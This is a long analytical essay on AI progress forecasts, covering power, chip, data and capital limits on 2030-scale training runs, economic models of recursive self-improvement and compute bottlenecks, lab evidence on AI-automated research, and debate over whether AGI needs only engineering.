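Epoch calculated the power for the 2030 run from that of Llama 3.1 405B, whose chips and cooling needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or about 6 gigawatts. If 4-bit training works as well as NVIDIA reports, 3 gigawatts might be enough.

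Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Elon Musk's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is 35 times the power that Llama 3.1 needed two years earlier. That much power could run about 550,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch's 2030 run is 50 times larger, a gap that fourfold annual growth would close in just under three years.

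The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide and expects another 120 by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. In the agency's satellite survey of 93 large AI sites, capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

Other forecasters expect much faster growth. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) predict that 50 gigawatts will be added in 2027 alone. They count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites, due for delivery that year. That count makes the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25 gigawatts look low, but the forecast comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market.

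Forecasts like these can be right even if many projects are delayed, because the forecasters may not have relied on companies' announcements. Sims (2026) reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the AI data centres planned for the US in 2026 to be late or cancelled. Companies had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts, but only about 5 were under construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. SemiAnalysis replied that its forecasts for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites and less than 5% for rented ones.

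How long a power shortage lasts depends on where the electricity comes from. Renewable power plants take one to five years to build, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Epoch thought developers could expand supply with gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to do so.

Many companies are avoiding the wait by generating electricity on site. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. They say shortages of large gas turbines were easier to get round than many had feared, because other manufacturers supplied different equipment. Companies can therefore avoid some of the delay by paying more for on-site power.

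Politics can also hold up construction. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis considered most of the 2027 buildout secure but called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to US construction. A government could lift such a freeze in a day, but developers would still need a year or more to build what they had postponed.

### Chips and memory

In 2024, Epoch identified two bottlenecks in chip production: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory. It expected manufacturers to expand both enough to supply the equivalent of about 100 million H100s for a single training run by 2030.

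Patel names memory as one of the three main bottlenecks, along with processors and power, and predicts an enormous shortage. Sims describes how AI data centres have already taken so much memory and storage that PCs and game consoles have become more expensive. This shortage comes from a lack of factories, but Dettmers's point about distance would hold even if memory chips were free.

Patel expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. He is less worried about electricity in the US, and Ontiveros and colleagues also think the shortage could move from data centres to chips. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip, so manufacturers have to decide how much to supply in 2030 well before they know the demand.

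Money isn't the main obstacle to building the factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that they cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI hardware, and that NVIDIA could afford to subsidise an entire new generation of them.

### Data and communication delay

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, and Epoch expects that to grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the data available for training. Developers also reuse data and train models on text that other models generated.

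The need for data grows more slowly than compute. A common rule from the Chinchilla study is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, four times the compute needs only twice the data, because the model also doubles in size. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 800 trillion tokens, or roughly 600 trillion words. The web of 2030 might contain that much, but a lot of it would be useless for training.

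Building more infrastructure cannot relieve the shortage of human-written text, because people will write only a limited amount by 2030. Developers can generate synthetic data as fast as their computers allow, but they need a way to check its quality, and checking is easier in mathematics and programming than in most other subjects.

Communication delay is closer to a physical limit. During training, data passes through a network's layers in order and then back again before the model can update its parameters. Each pass takes a minimum time, however many chips work on it. Developers can process more examples in each pass, but beyond a certain number the extra examples improve the model very little. Larger models need more sequential steps, so above some size a training run can't finish in the time available.

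Epoch puts that point at 15 to 500 times the size of its 2030 run. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, developers would reach it between about 2032 and 2034. Signals can't travel faster than light, but Epoch's estimate is for modern GPU systems. Different network layouts or training methods could raise the limit, though nobody can say how long those would take to develop.

### Money and the rest of the economy

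Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about $437 billion in 2025 and $716 billion in 2026, with many estimates for 2027 above $850 billion. These sums are hard to reconcile with the fastest construction forecasts. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) use a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*. At that price, 50 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion, nearly three times what the largest cloud companies may spend in 2027. Other companies and governments will pay for some of it, but many of the buildings could be finished before anyone fills them with chips.

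Spending would have to grow much faster to keep compute growing fourfold a year. If hardware gets 30% cheaper each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, spending would have to rise 2.8-fold each year. Starting from $716 billion in 2026, it would pass $5 trillion in 2028 and reach about $44 trillion in 2030, more than the US economy produces in a year.

The largest training run can grow faster than total spending for a while, because a company can train for longer or use more of its chips for a single model. Epoch thought one run might use about a quarter of US AI capacity by 2030. That share can't exceed 100%, so these gains run out too.

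Giant clusters also require growth in the industries that supply them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that for two decades data centres took over power infrastructure that US factories had left behind. Google's first data centre was across from a former aluminium plant. Now the makers of transformers, turbines and cables have to expand, and so do their suppliers. AI companies can afford to pay them, but a manufacturer will hesitate to build a factory for a boom that might end before the factory opens. These constraints are a good reason to expect delays and a strong reason to doubt decades of fourfold growth, but they don't show that the necessary industries can't grow.

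The constraints sort into laws, delays and prices as follows:

| Constraint | Kind | Time to relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data within and between chips | Physical law, though its cost depends on the design | Never entirely; new designs take years |
| Data-centre construction | Delay | 12 to 18 months |
| Power stations | Delay | 1 to 5 years |
| Transmission lines | Delay | Often a decade or more |
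| Permits | Political delay | Until officials change the rules |
| Packaging, memory and chip factories | Delay | Several years |
| Human-written data | Shortage | No quick relief; other data can partly replace it |
| Capital | Price | Depends on what AI earns |

Developers can probably overcome the delays in time for something like Epoch's 2030 run, but the price will eventually force growth in compute to slow. How much it slows depends largely on whether Dettmers is right about chips. Suppose spending on AI eventually grows only 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy. Compute will still grow by almost half every year if hardware keeps getting 30% cheaper annually, but by only 3% if hardware stops getting cheaper.

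## Whether rising difficulty rules out fast self-improvement

AI progress could stay fast even if growth in compute slows, provided AI systems take over much of the research that improves them. Naam argued in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* that rising difficulty would prevent runaway self-improvement. He wrote that if designing intelligence is an n² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

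The 70% figure can't be right, because an AI that is better at research than its makers should manage at least what they did. Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. Suppose the team is at level 1 and the AI it built is at level 2. If difficulty grows as n², the team completed a design four times as hard as a level-1 design. The AI can do twice as much, so it can complete a design eight times as hard as level 1. That design has a level of √8, or about 2.83, which makes the successor 41% more intelligent than the AI that designed it. Naam gets 70% because he divides by √2 instead of multiplying.

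In a follow-up post, which Gwern quotes, Naam assumed that a designer at level 1 can build level 2. With n² difficulty, a designer at level I then builds a successor at level 2√I. Other kinds of difficulty give other sequences:

| Difficulty of designing level I | Levels of the first four AIs | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2, 4, 8, 16 | None |
| I to the power 1.1 | 2, 3.76, 6.66, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| I² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
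| eᴵ | 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. That is correct under this rule, but improvement can stop at any level. If difficulty rises only slightly faster than intelligence, as in the second row, improvement stops at about 2,000 times the original team's level.

### When research accumulates

The rule also implies that an AI at level 4 can build only another AI at level 4, however many times it tries, because every project has the same length and starts from nothing. Real researchers build on earlier results, and an AI that started from its predecessor's notes, or worked for twice as long, could get further.

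Suppose instead that reaching level I takes a total research effort of Iᵖ, and that a system at level I supplies effort at rate I. The total effort then grows at rate I, so

d(Iᵖ)/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = I²⁻ᵖ / p

This has the same form as the growth model kAʳ, with r = 2 − p. In the next table, every system starts at level 1, and one unit of time is how long a level-1 team takes to supply one unit of effort.

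| p | Growth | Time to level 2 | Time to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Runaway, infinite at time 1 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Exponential | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Linear | 2 | 198 |
| 3 | Slower than linear | 4.5 | about 15,000 |

With n² difficulty, intelligence now grows at a constant speed and passes level 4. Naam is still right that there is no runaway, but growth no longer has a ceiling.

Naam's calculations also leave out the new hardware that other people would supply over time. If compute grows exponentially and multiplies the research effort, intelligence eventually grows exponentially for any p above 1. For example, if compute quadruples every year, intelligence eventually quadruples every year if p is 2 and doubles if p is 3. This exponential growth ends when the outside supply stops growing. But if the AI's own earnings pay for the hardware, and compute rises in proportion to intelligence,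 a p of 2 gives exponential growth without outside help.

The outcome depends mostly on p. Complexity theory doesn't provide its value, because "design a better AI" isn't a problem with a fixed mathematical definition, so researchers have to measure it. They usually measure 1/p, the return to research, which is the number of times performance doubles when total research effort doubles. In this model, a return above 1 produces runaway growth, and a return below 1 produces growth that gradually slows. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to Drake's equation for estimating the number of alien civilisations, because the answer also depends on multiplying quantities that nobody knows precisely.

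### Scarce compute in AI research

A software intelligence explosion would be runaway AI progress from better algorithms alone, without new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, finds that in its model the feedback from AI improving AI is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, the first AI systems to fully automate AI research might create dramatically better ones within months.

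Eth and Davidson expect two obstacles to slow progress but think plausible workarounds exist. A fixed amount of compute limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation could take months. In a companion model, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compute for experiments stays constant while research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Progress in that model can accelerate only if more labour remains useful when compute doesn't grow.

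Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely make up for missing compute by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck. For example, with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, an infinite number of researchers working with today's compute would achieve only twice as much as today's researchers do.

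Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A company that can easily replace one with the other should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. They fitted the equation

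ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and employees was 2.58, so a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices would lead a company to use about 28% more compute per employee. On this estimate, compute wouldn't block an intelligence explosion.

But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted another version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier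 to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

They repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ for all research compute | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

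Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar. The 0.89 estimate is an exception because it is below the threshold of 1, although only by about one standard error.

The data on research compute are a greater weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the estimates near zero contain no independent information about how much companies experimented. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimates badly wrong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training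 runs.

Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) describe experts who disagree sharply about whether a lack of new ideas or compute would block the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

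### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute from outside. They describe each link in the feedback loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying three links gives the strength of the loop:

1. The return to research is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so the return is about 1.
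2. Better algorithms produce more capable models. Tripling their efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. More capable models do more research. Nobody has measured this link well.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, growth fades unless people keep adding researchers or compute. With the values above, a gain of seven ECI points would have to triple research effort to keep the loop going, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

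Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, there was no clear evidence that AI raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, or 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

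The fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. The best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, so this increase is only about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. These estimates are also self-reported, and most people find such gains hard to judge. In a May 2026 review, METR found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the risks of automated research, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

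The threshold itself is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Keeping their other numbers fixed gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

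The last estimate counts improvements throughout a model's development, not just in its initial training. If it is correct, Anthropic's 9% is already above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. Writing for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

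Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. As in Amdahl's law, total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, and further gains in that step save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this because AI will probably improve some parts of the process much faster than others. Some algorithms, such as GPU kernels, also have little room left for improvement.

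Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In the extreme case, doubling the quality of the algorithms does nothing until compute grows to match, so automated researchers could produce excellent ideas and then have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has brought larger gains at large scales. They add that developers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more compute, and might find different ones if they didn't expect it.

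The loop could also improve AI research without improving much else, because most other work is harder to check than software. If AI became far better only at optimising algorithms, the effect on the wider economy might be small. No existing learning method needs as little data as people do, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the hope that AI researchers will invent one, which would let later systems pick up other fields quickly.

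### Evidence from the laboratories

AI companies report that AI now does much of their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

If AI made a quarter of all research work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by at most a third. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Marcus's *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* says the company has shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. That fairly describes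 the code figures, but Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He no longer relies on an n² rule. Much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Without human help, its models completed only 86% of the tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tests.

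Naam notes that the comparison involves different models and different tasks. The 15-minute figure is good evidence that AI can't yet do research by itself for weeks. But it is weaker evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop, because an agent that needs help once an hour may still save a researcher most of a day's work.

Naam also sees no sign that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can raise the pace once even if AI isn't speeding up AI research, so acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is driving its own improvement.

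In a later report on Anthropic, METR tries to separate these causes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found in late 2025. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the loop is already stronger than Naam's evidence suggests. But METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, so outsiders can't check the result. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that its pace could now be twice that of 2024–2025. This seems to weaken the company's September finding, although the pace may have changed less than that.

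The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted by Noahpinion, makes a different case against Naam's view. AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems within a few years, and Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because people can check many of its results. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work each week as a person. How much this extra labour would increase progress depends on σ. It could lead to far more progress if researchers can replace compute, but at most twice as much in the earlier example where σ is 0.5.

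Even with enough compute, many agents may duplicate each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that repetition and waste will increase as developers add agents, so AI will become central to research without setting off runaway self-improvement. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their evidence is that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, as we would expect if p were above 1. But companies can still make faster progress for as long as their research effort grows quickly enough.

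### Fast progress below a distant ceiling

Rising difficulty can rule out runaway self-improvement and still allow fast progress. Exponential growth can be fast or slow. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without producing a wealth explosion.

Suppose AI takes over all algorithmic research and immediately makes it ten times as fast, while compute stays fixed. Today's pace is a threefold gain in efficiency each year. As in Forethought's model, let research labour grow in proportion to that efficiency. If p is above 1, the pace then falls as new ideas get harder to find. The table shows how much algorithms improve before progress slows to today's pace, and how long that takes:

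| p | Gain in efficiency | Time taken | Time at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 10 months | 2.1 years |
| 1.5 | 100 times | 1.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.25 | 10,000 times | 3.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 1 | A trillion times | 2.5 years | 25 years |

In the last row the pace never falls, so improvement continues until it reaches a ceiling. The table sets that ceiling at a trillionfold improvement, the midpoint of Forethought's estimate of how much better software could get. The other three accelerations end far below the ceiling because research gets harder, so its exact height doesn't affect them.

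The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and scarce compute could make it much smaller. Today's pace also depends on companies adding researchers and chips every year, and the table leaves out that growth once AI takes over the research. But if p is 1.25 and the tenfold speed-up holds, AI developers would get more than eight years of algorithmic progress in a little over three years, even though each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

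## The claim that only engineering remains

Most of the obstacles that slow AI down are shortages, prices or delays, not laws of nature. People often sum this up by saying that AGI is now "just engineering", which can mean three different things:

- No law of physics forbids AGI.
- Building it takes no new scientific idea.
- It will come soon.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Physics, or a working example such as the brain, can show that human-level intelligence is possible. To learn whether AGI requires a new idea, researchers have to look at what current methods still can't do and why. Predicting a date requires estimating how much work is left and how fast it is going.

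None of the claims implies another. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI*, says that Newton could in principle have calculated from a Saturn rocket's specifications whether it would reach the Moon. Physics permitted the journey, and Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687, but people did not land on the Moon until 1969. A field that lacks an essential idea may find it next year, so someone can expect AGI soon and still think it needs a breakthrough.

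### What physics permits

The physicist David Deutsch has put the claim about physics in its most general form. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which sive.rs summarises, he argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of knowledge can stop people from achieving it. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose people could never bring about some physical change, whatever they knew.
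2. That would be a regularity in nature, which experiments could test.
3. Regularities in nature have explanations, so some law of nature would explain this one.
4. That law would then forbid the change.

Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything that no law of nature forbids, given the right knowledge. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* notes that this can sound like the tautology that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. But the principle does rule out any permanent barrier other than a law of nature or ignorance. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, he applied the same idea to knowledge itself, saying that only the laws of physics can make creating it impossible.

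Deutsch applied physics to AGI more directly in a 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School. He argued that a general-purpose computer with the right program, given enough time and memory, can imitate anything a physical object can do, in as much detail as anyone wants. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does. Objections based on energy concern the condition about time and memory, since a program that needed the output of the Sun would be useless in practice. The best reply is that the brain itself runs on 20 watts.

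Neither argument gives a date. Deutsch is completely confident that AGI is possible, but he thinks nobody can foresee what people will discover, because foreseeing a discovery would mean having already made it. In the 2012 essay he wrote that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, because researchers didn't understand how people create new explanations. He thought a single missing idea might be enough, but it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". According to a summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he said in a talk that AGI was inevitable but very hard, and that there was no sign it was imminent.

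He did expect the idea to be fairly simple. Humans have general intelligence and apes don't, so he reasoned that the relevant information must lie in the small differences between their DNA. This has the same weakness as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument from genome size, because a short answer can take a very long search to find.

### Statements that the path is known

OpenAI's leaders have often said that the important ideas are already in place. In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported that OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI is a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In February, Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the technical road ahead "looks fairly clear". In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that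 most of the path "is now lit" and that the least likely part of the work was over. In December, in the anniversary post *Ten years*, he called OpenAI "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade.

Part of his evidence was scaling. *Three Observations* states that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the laws predicting this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. If so, each tenfold increase in resources would produce the same gain in intelligence, and developers could reach AGI by buying enough resources. But the measured laws predict how well a model guesses text, and nobody has shown what level of performance at that task, if any, corresponds to AGI.

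Altman's statements became bolder in 2026, then more guarded. He told Forbes that February that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", which he later called "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", as Gizmodo reported. In his correction, quoted in techyes's *Sam Altman kinda sorta almost declares AGI*, he said AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but that he didn't think it needed a big one. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Forbes that he didn't think "we are anywhere close".

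OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more definite in a 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said OpenAI had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". This is a forecast, though he presents it as a result. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December Altman expected progress to accelerate again in 2027.

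In his remark about medium-sized breakthroughs, Altman concedes that some ideas are missing. Needing many modest breakthroughs isn't obviously better than needing one big one. If ten are essential, and each independently has a 90% chance of arriving within five years, the chance of having all ten by then is about 35%. The odds are better if researchers can work around some of the missing breakthroughs.

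The definition of AGI has shifted too. In another interview, reported by Windows Central, Altman said that nobody had defined AGI and proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by". He suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he would define as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, of being US president, running a major company or leading a large laboratory. If AGI has already gone by, OpenAI may well have known how to build it in January 2025, but AGI in that sense would be a much smaller achievement than a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

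Altman and Brockman have seen unreleased systems, but they also need to persuade investors. According to Forbes India's profile *Sam Altman*, OpenAI was reportedly seeking another $100 billion at the time. The accuracy of the two men's predictions is a better guide than their confidence. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out novel insights. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts suggest he was right, if a good share of the proofs hold up.

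### Why engineering might be easier than discovery

Optimists argue that if no major idea is missing, only engineering problems remain, and people reliably solve those given enough time, however hard they are. Engineers know what they are trying to build and can measure how far short they are. They can divide the work among thousands of people and try several designs at once, and more money usually helps. A missing scientific idea is different, because nobody knows what it will look like or which team to fund.

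Anyone who learns that only engineering remains should raise their estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years, but the argument doesn't establish by how much. Among people who regard hardware as the main remaining obstacle to superintelligence, some expect it in 10 to 30 years and others in 100 to 200.

Successful projects are also easy to remember. Altman keeps a rod of depleted uranium to illustrate how fast a discovery in physics can become a technology. He told Forbes that the atomic bomb came a couple of decades after the theory. But engineers can also solve a problem and find that few customers will pay for the solution. Altman's collection includes a fan blade from the engine of a Concorde, which flew well but was bought by only two airlines. No airline has carried passengers at supersonic speed since 2003.

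A stronger reason to expect speed is that machines may do the engineering. Deutsch objects to the saying that invention is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, because people can automate the perspiration. Altman said in December that OpenAI's next models would have "no problem" with tasks that need very complicated engineering. If he is right, it would be very good news for AI developers that only engineering remains. They would still have to wait for chips and power stations, and AI research might run short of compute for experiments.

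### The case that ideas are missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest advocates of scaling, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and said that a second student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

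Sutskever thinks the recipe is incomplete, but he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was only 5 to 20 years away.

Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for recognising images, is more sceptical of language models. He argues that people learn most of what they know about the world by seeing it and acting in it. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads in training. Video is also harder to predict than text, because a model can give a probability to every possible next token, but there are far too many possible next frames. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict an abstract description of what will happen, leaving out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves.

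He has also argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong on long answers, because each token adds another chance of error. This objection has held up less well than the others, since the agents in METR's tests and the million-move Tower of Hanoi run both did far better on long tasks than it predicts.

Sceptics have also drawn up lists of research problems that someone must solve before AGI is possible. These are the usual entries:

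| Problem | What AI would have to do | How the objection stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical planning | Break a large goal into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still | Much weaker: agents complete about half of 12-hour software tasks |
| Generalisation | Cope with situations unlike its training data | Weaker in mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
| Reliability | Succeed 99.999% of the time where people do | Weaker, but agents still need much shorter tasks to succeed 80% of the time |
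| Data efficiency | Learn from one or a few examples | Largely intact for training |
| Continual learning | Keep learning on the job | Largely intact, with partial substitutes |
| Learning from video | Understand the physical world by watching it | Progress in software and mathematics is weak evidence either way |

AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates the problem of data efficiency. It started by imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each is more than 18 years of continuous play, and then needed much more practice against itself. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which weakens the objection somewhat, but training them to do so still takes far more text than anyone could read.

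Continual learning matters because developers typically release a model with its parameters fixed after training. Such a model is like an employee who forgets every working day and relies on notes. Good notes can help a great deal, and frequent retraining also helps, but neither is the same as getting better at a job by doing it, which is how most people become useful to an employer.

AI might also do without some of these abilities. A system that can read every published paper doesn't need to learn as much from each one as a scientist does. This works where data is plentiful, as in medicine and mathematics, but less well in a new company or the control room of an unfamiliar machine, where there are few examples to learn from.

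Deutsch, who doubts that any artificial evolution has ever created knowledge, proposes a harder test. It would start with a robot that can already walk, replace its program with random numbers and let random errors serve as mutations. If the robot ever walks better than it did originally, he will admit that he was mistaken. Starting from random numbers removes any knowledge the programmers supplied. FunSearch found a new mathematical object, but it wouldn't qualify because its language model learned from human writing. Mathematicians also learn from what others have written, though, so the test is better suited to showing where knowledge first comes from than to deciding whether a machine can add to it.

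### No theory of the distance

Evans objects more generally that nobody has a good theory of what general intelligence is, why people have more of it than dogs, or why language models work as well as they do. He accepts that AGI doesn't seem to break any law of physics. But he points out that the engineers of the Apollo programme knew how far away the Moon was and how much thrust they needed, whereas AI developers can see that their systems are improving but not how far they are from AGI or what reaching it would take.

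Forecasts have gone badly wrong before. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Evans rightly says that this is a reason to hesitate before believing today's experts, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Evans wrote in 2024 that nobody could plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to show when one would reach the other. METR's time horizons have since made such a chart possible, at least for software. If the trend continues from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours, longer horizons will take this long to reach:

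| Target horizon | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 1.3 years | 2 years |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 4.2 years | 6.8 years |

The dates are surprisingly close together for such different targets. But no theory establishes which target, if any, amounts to general intelligence, or whether a system that could do a year's programming could also run a school. Evans's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form: researchers can measure the rate of progress quite well in some fields, but they still don't know how far away general intelligence is.

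### Designing before the tools exist

It is easy to say that something is possible, but exploratory engineering offers a way to check the claim. The term, associated with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, means designing a machine within known physics before anyone has the tools to build it. Other people can then look for mistakes in the design.

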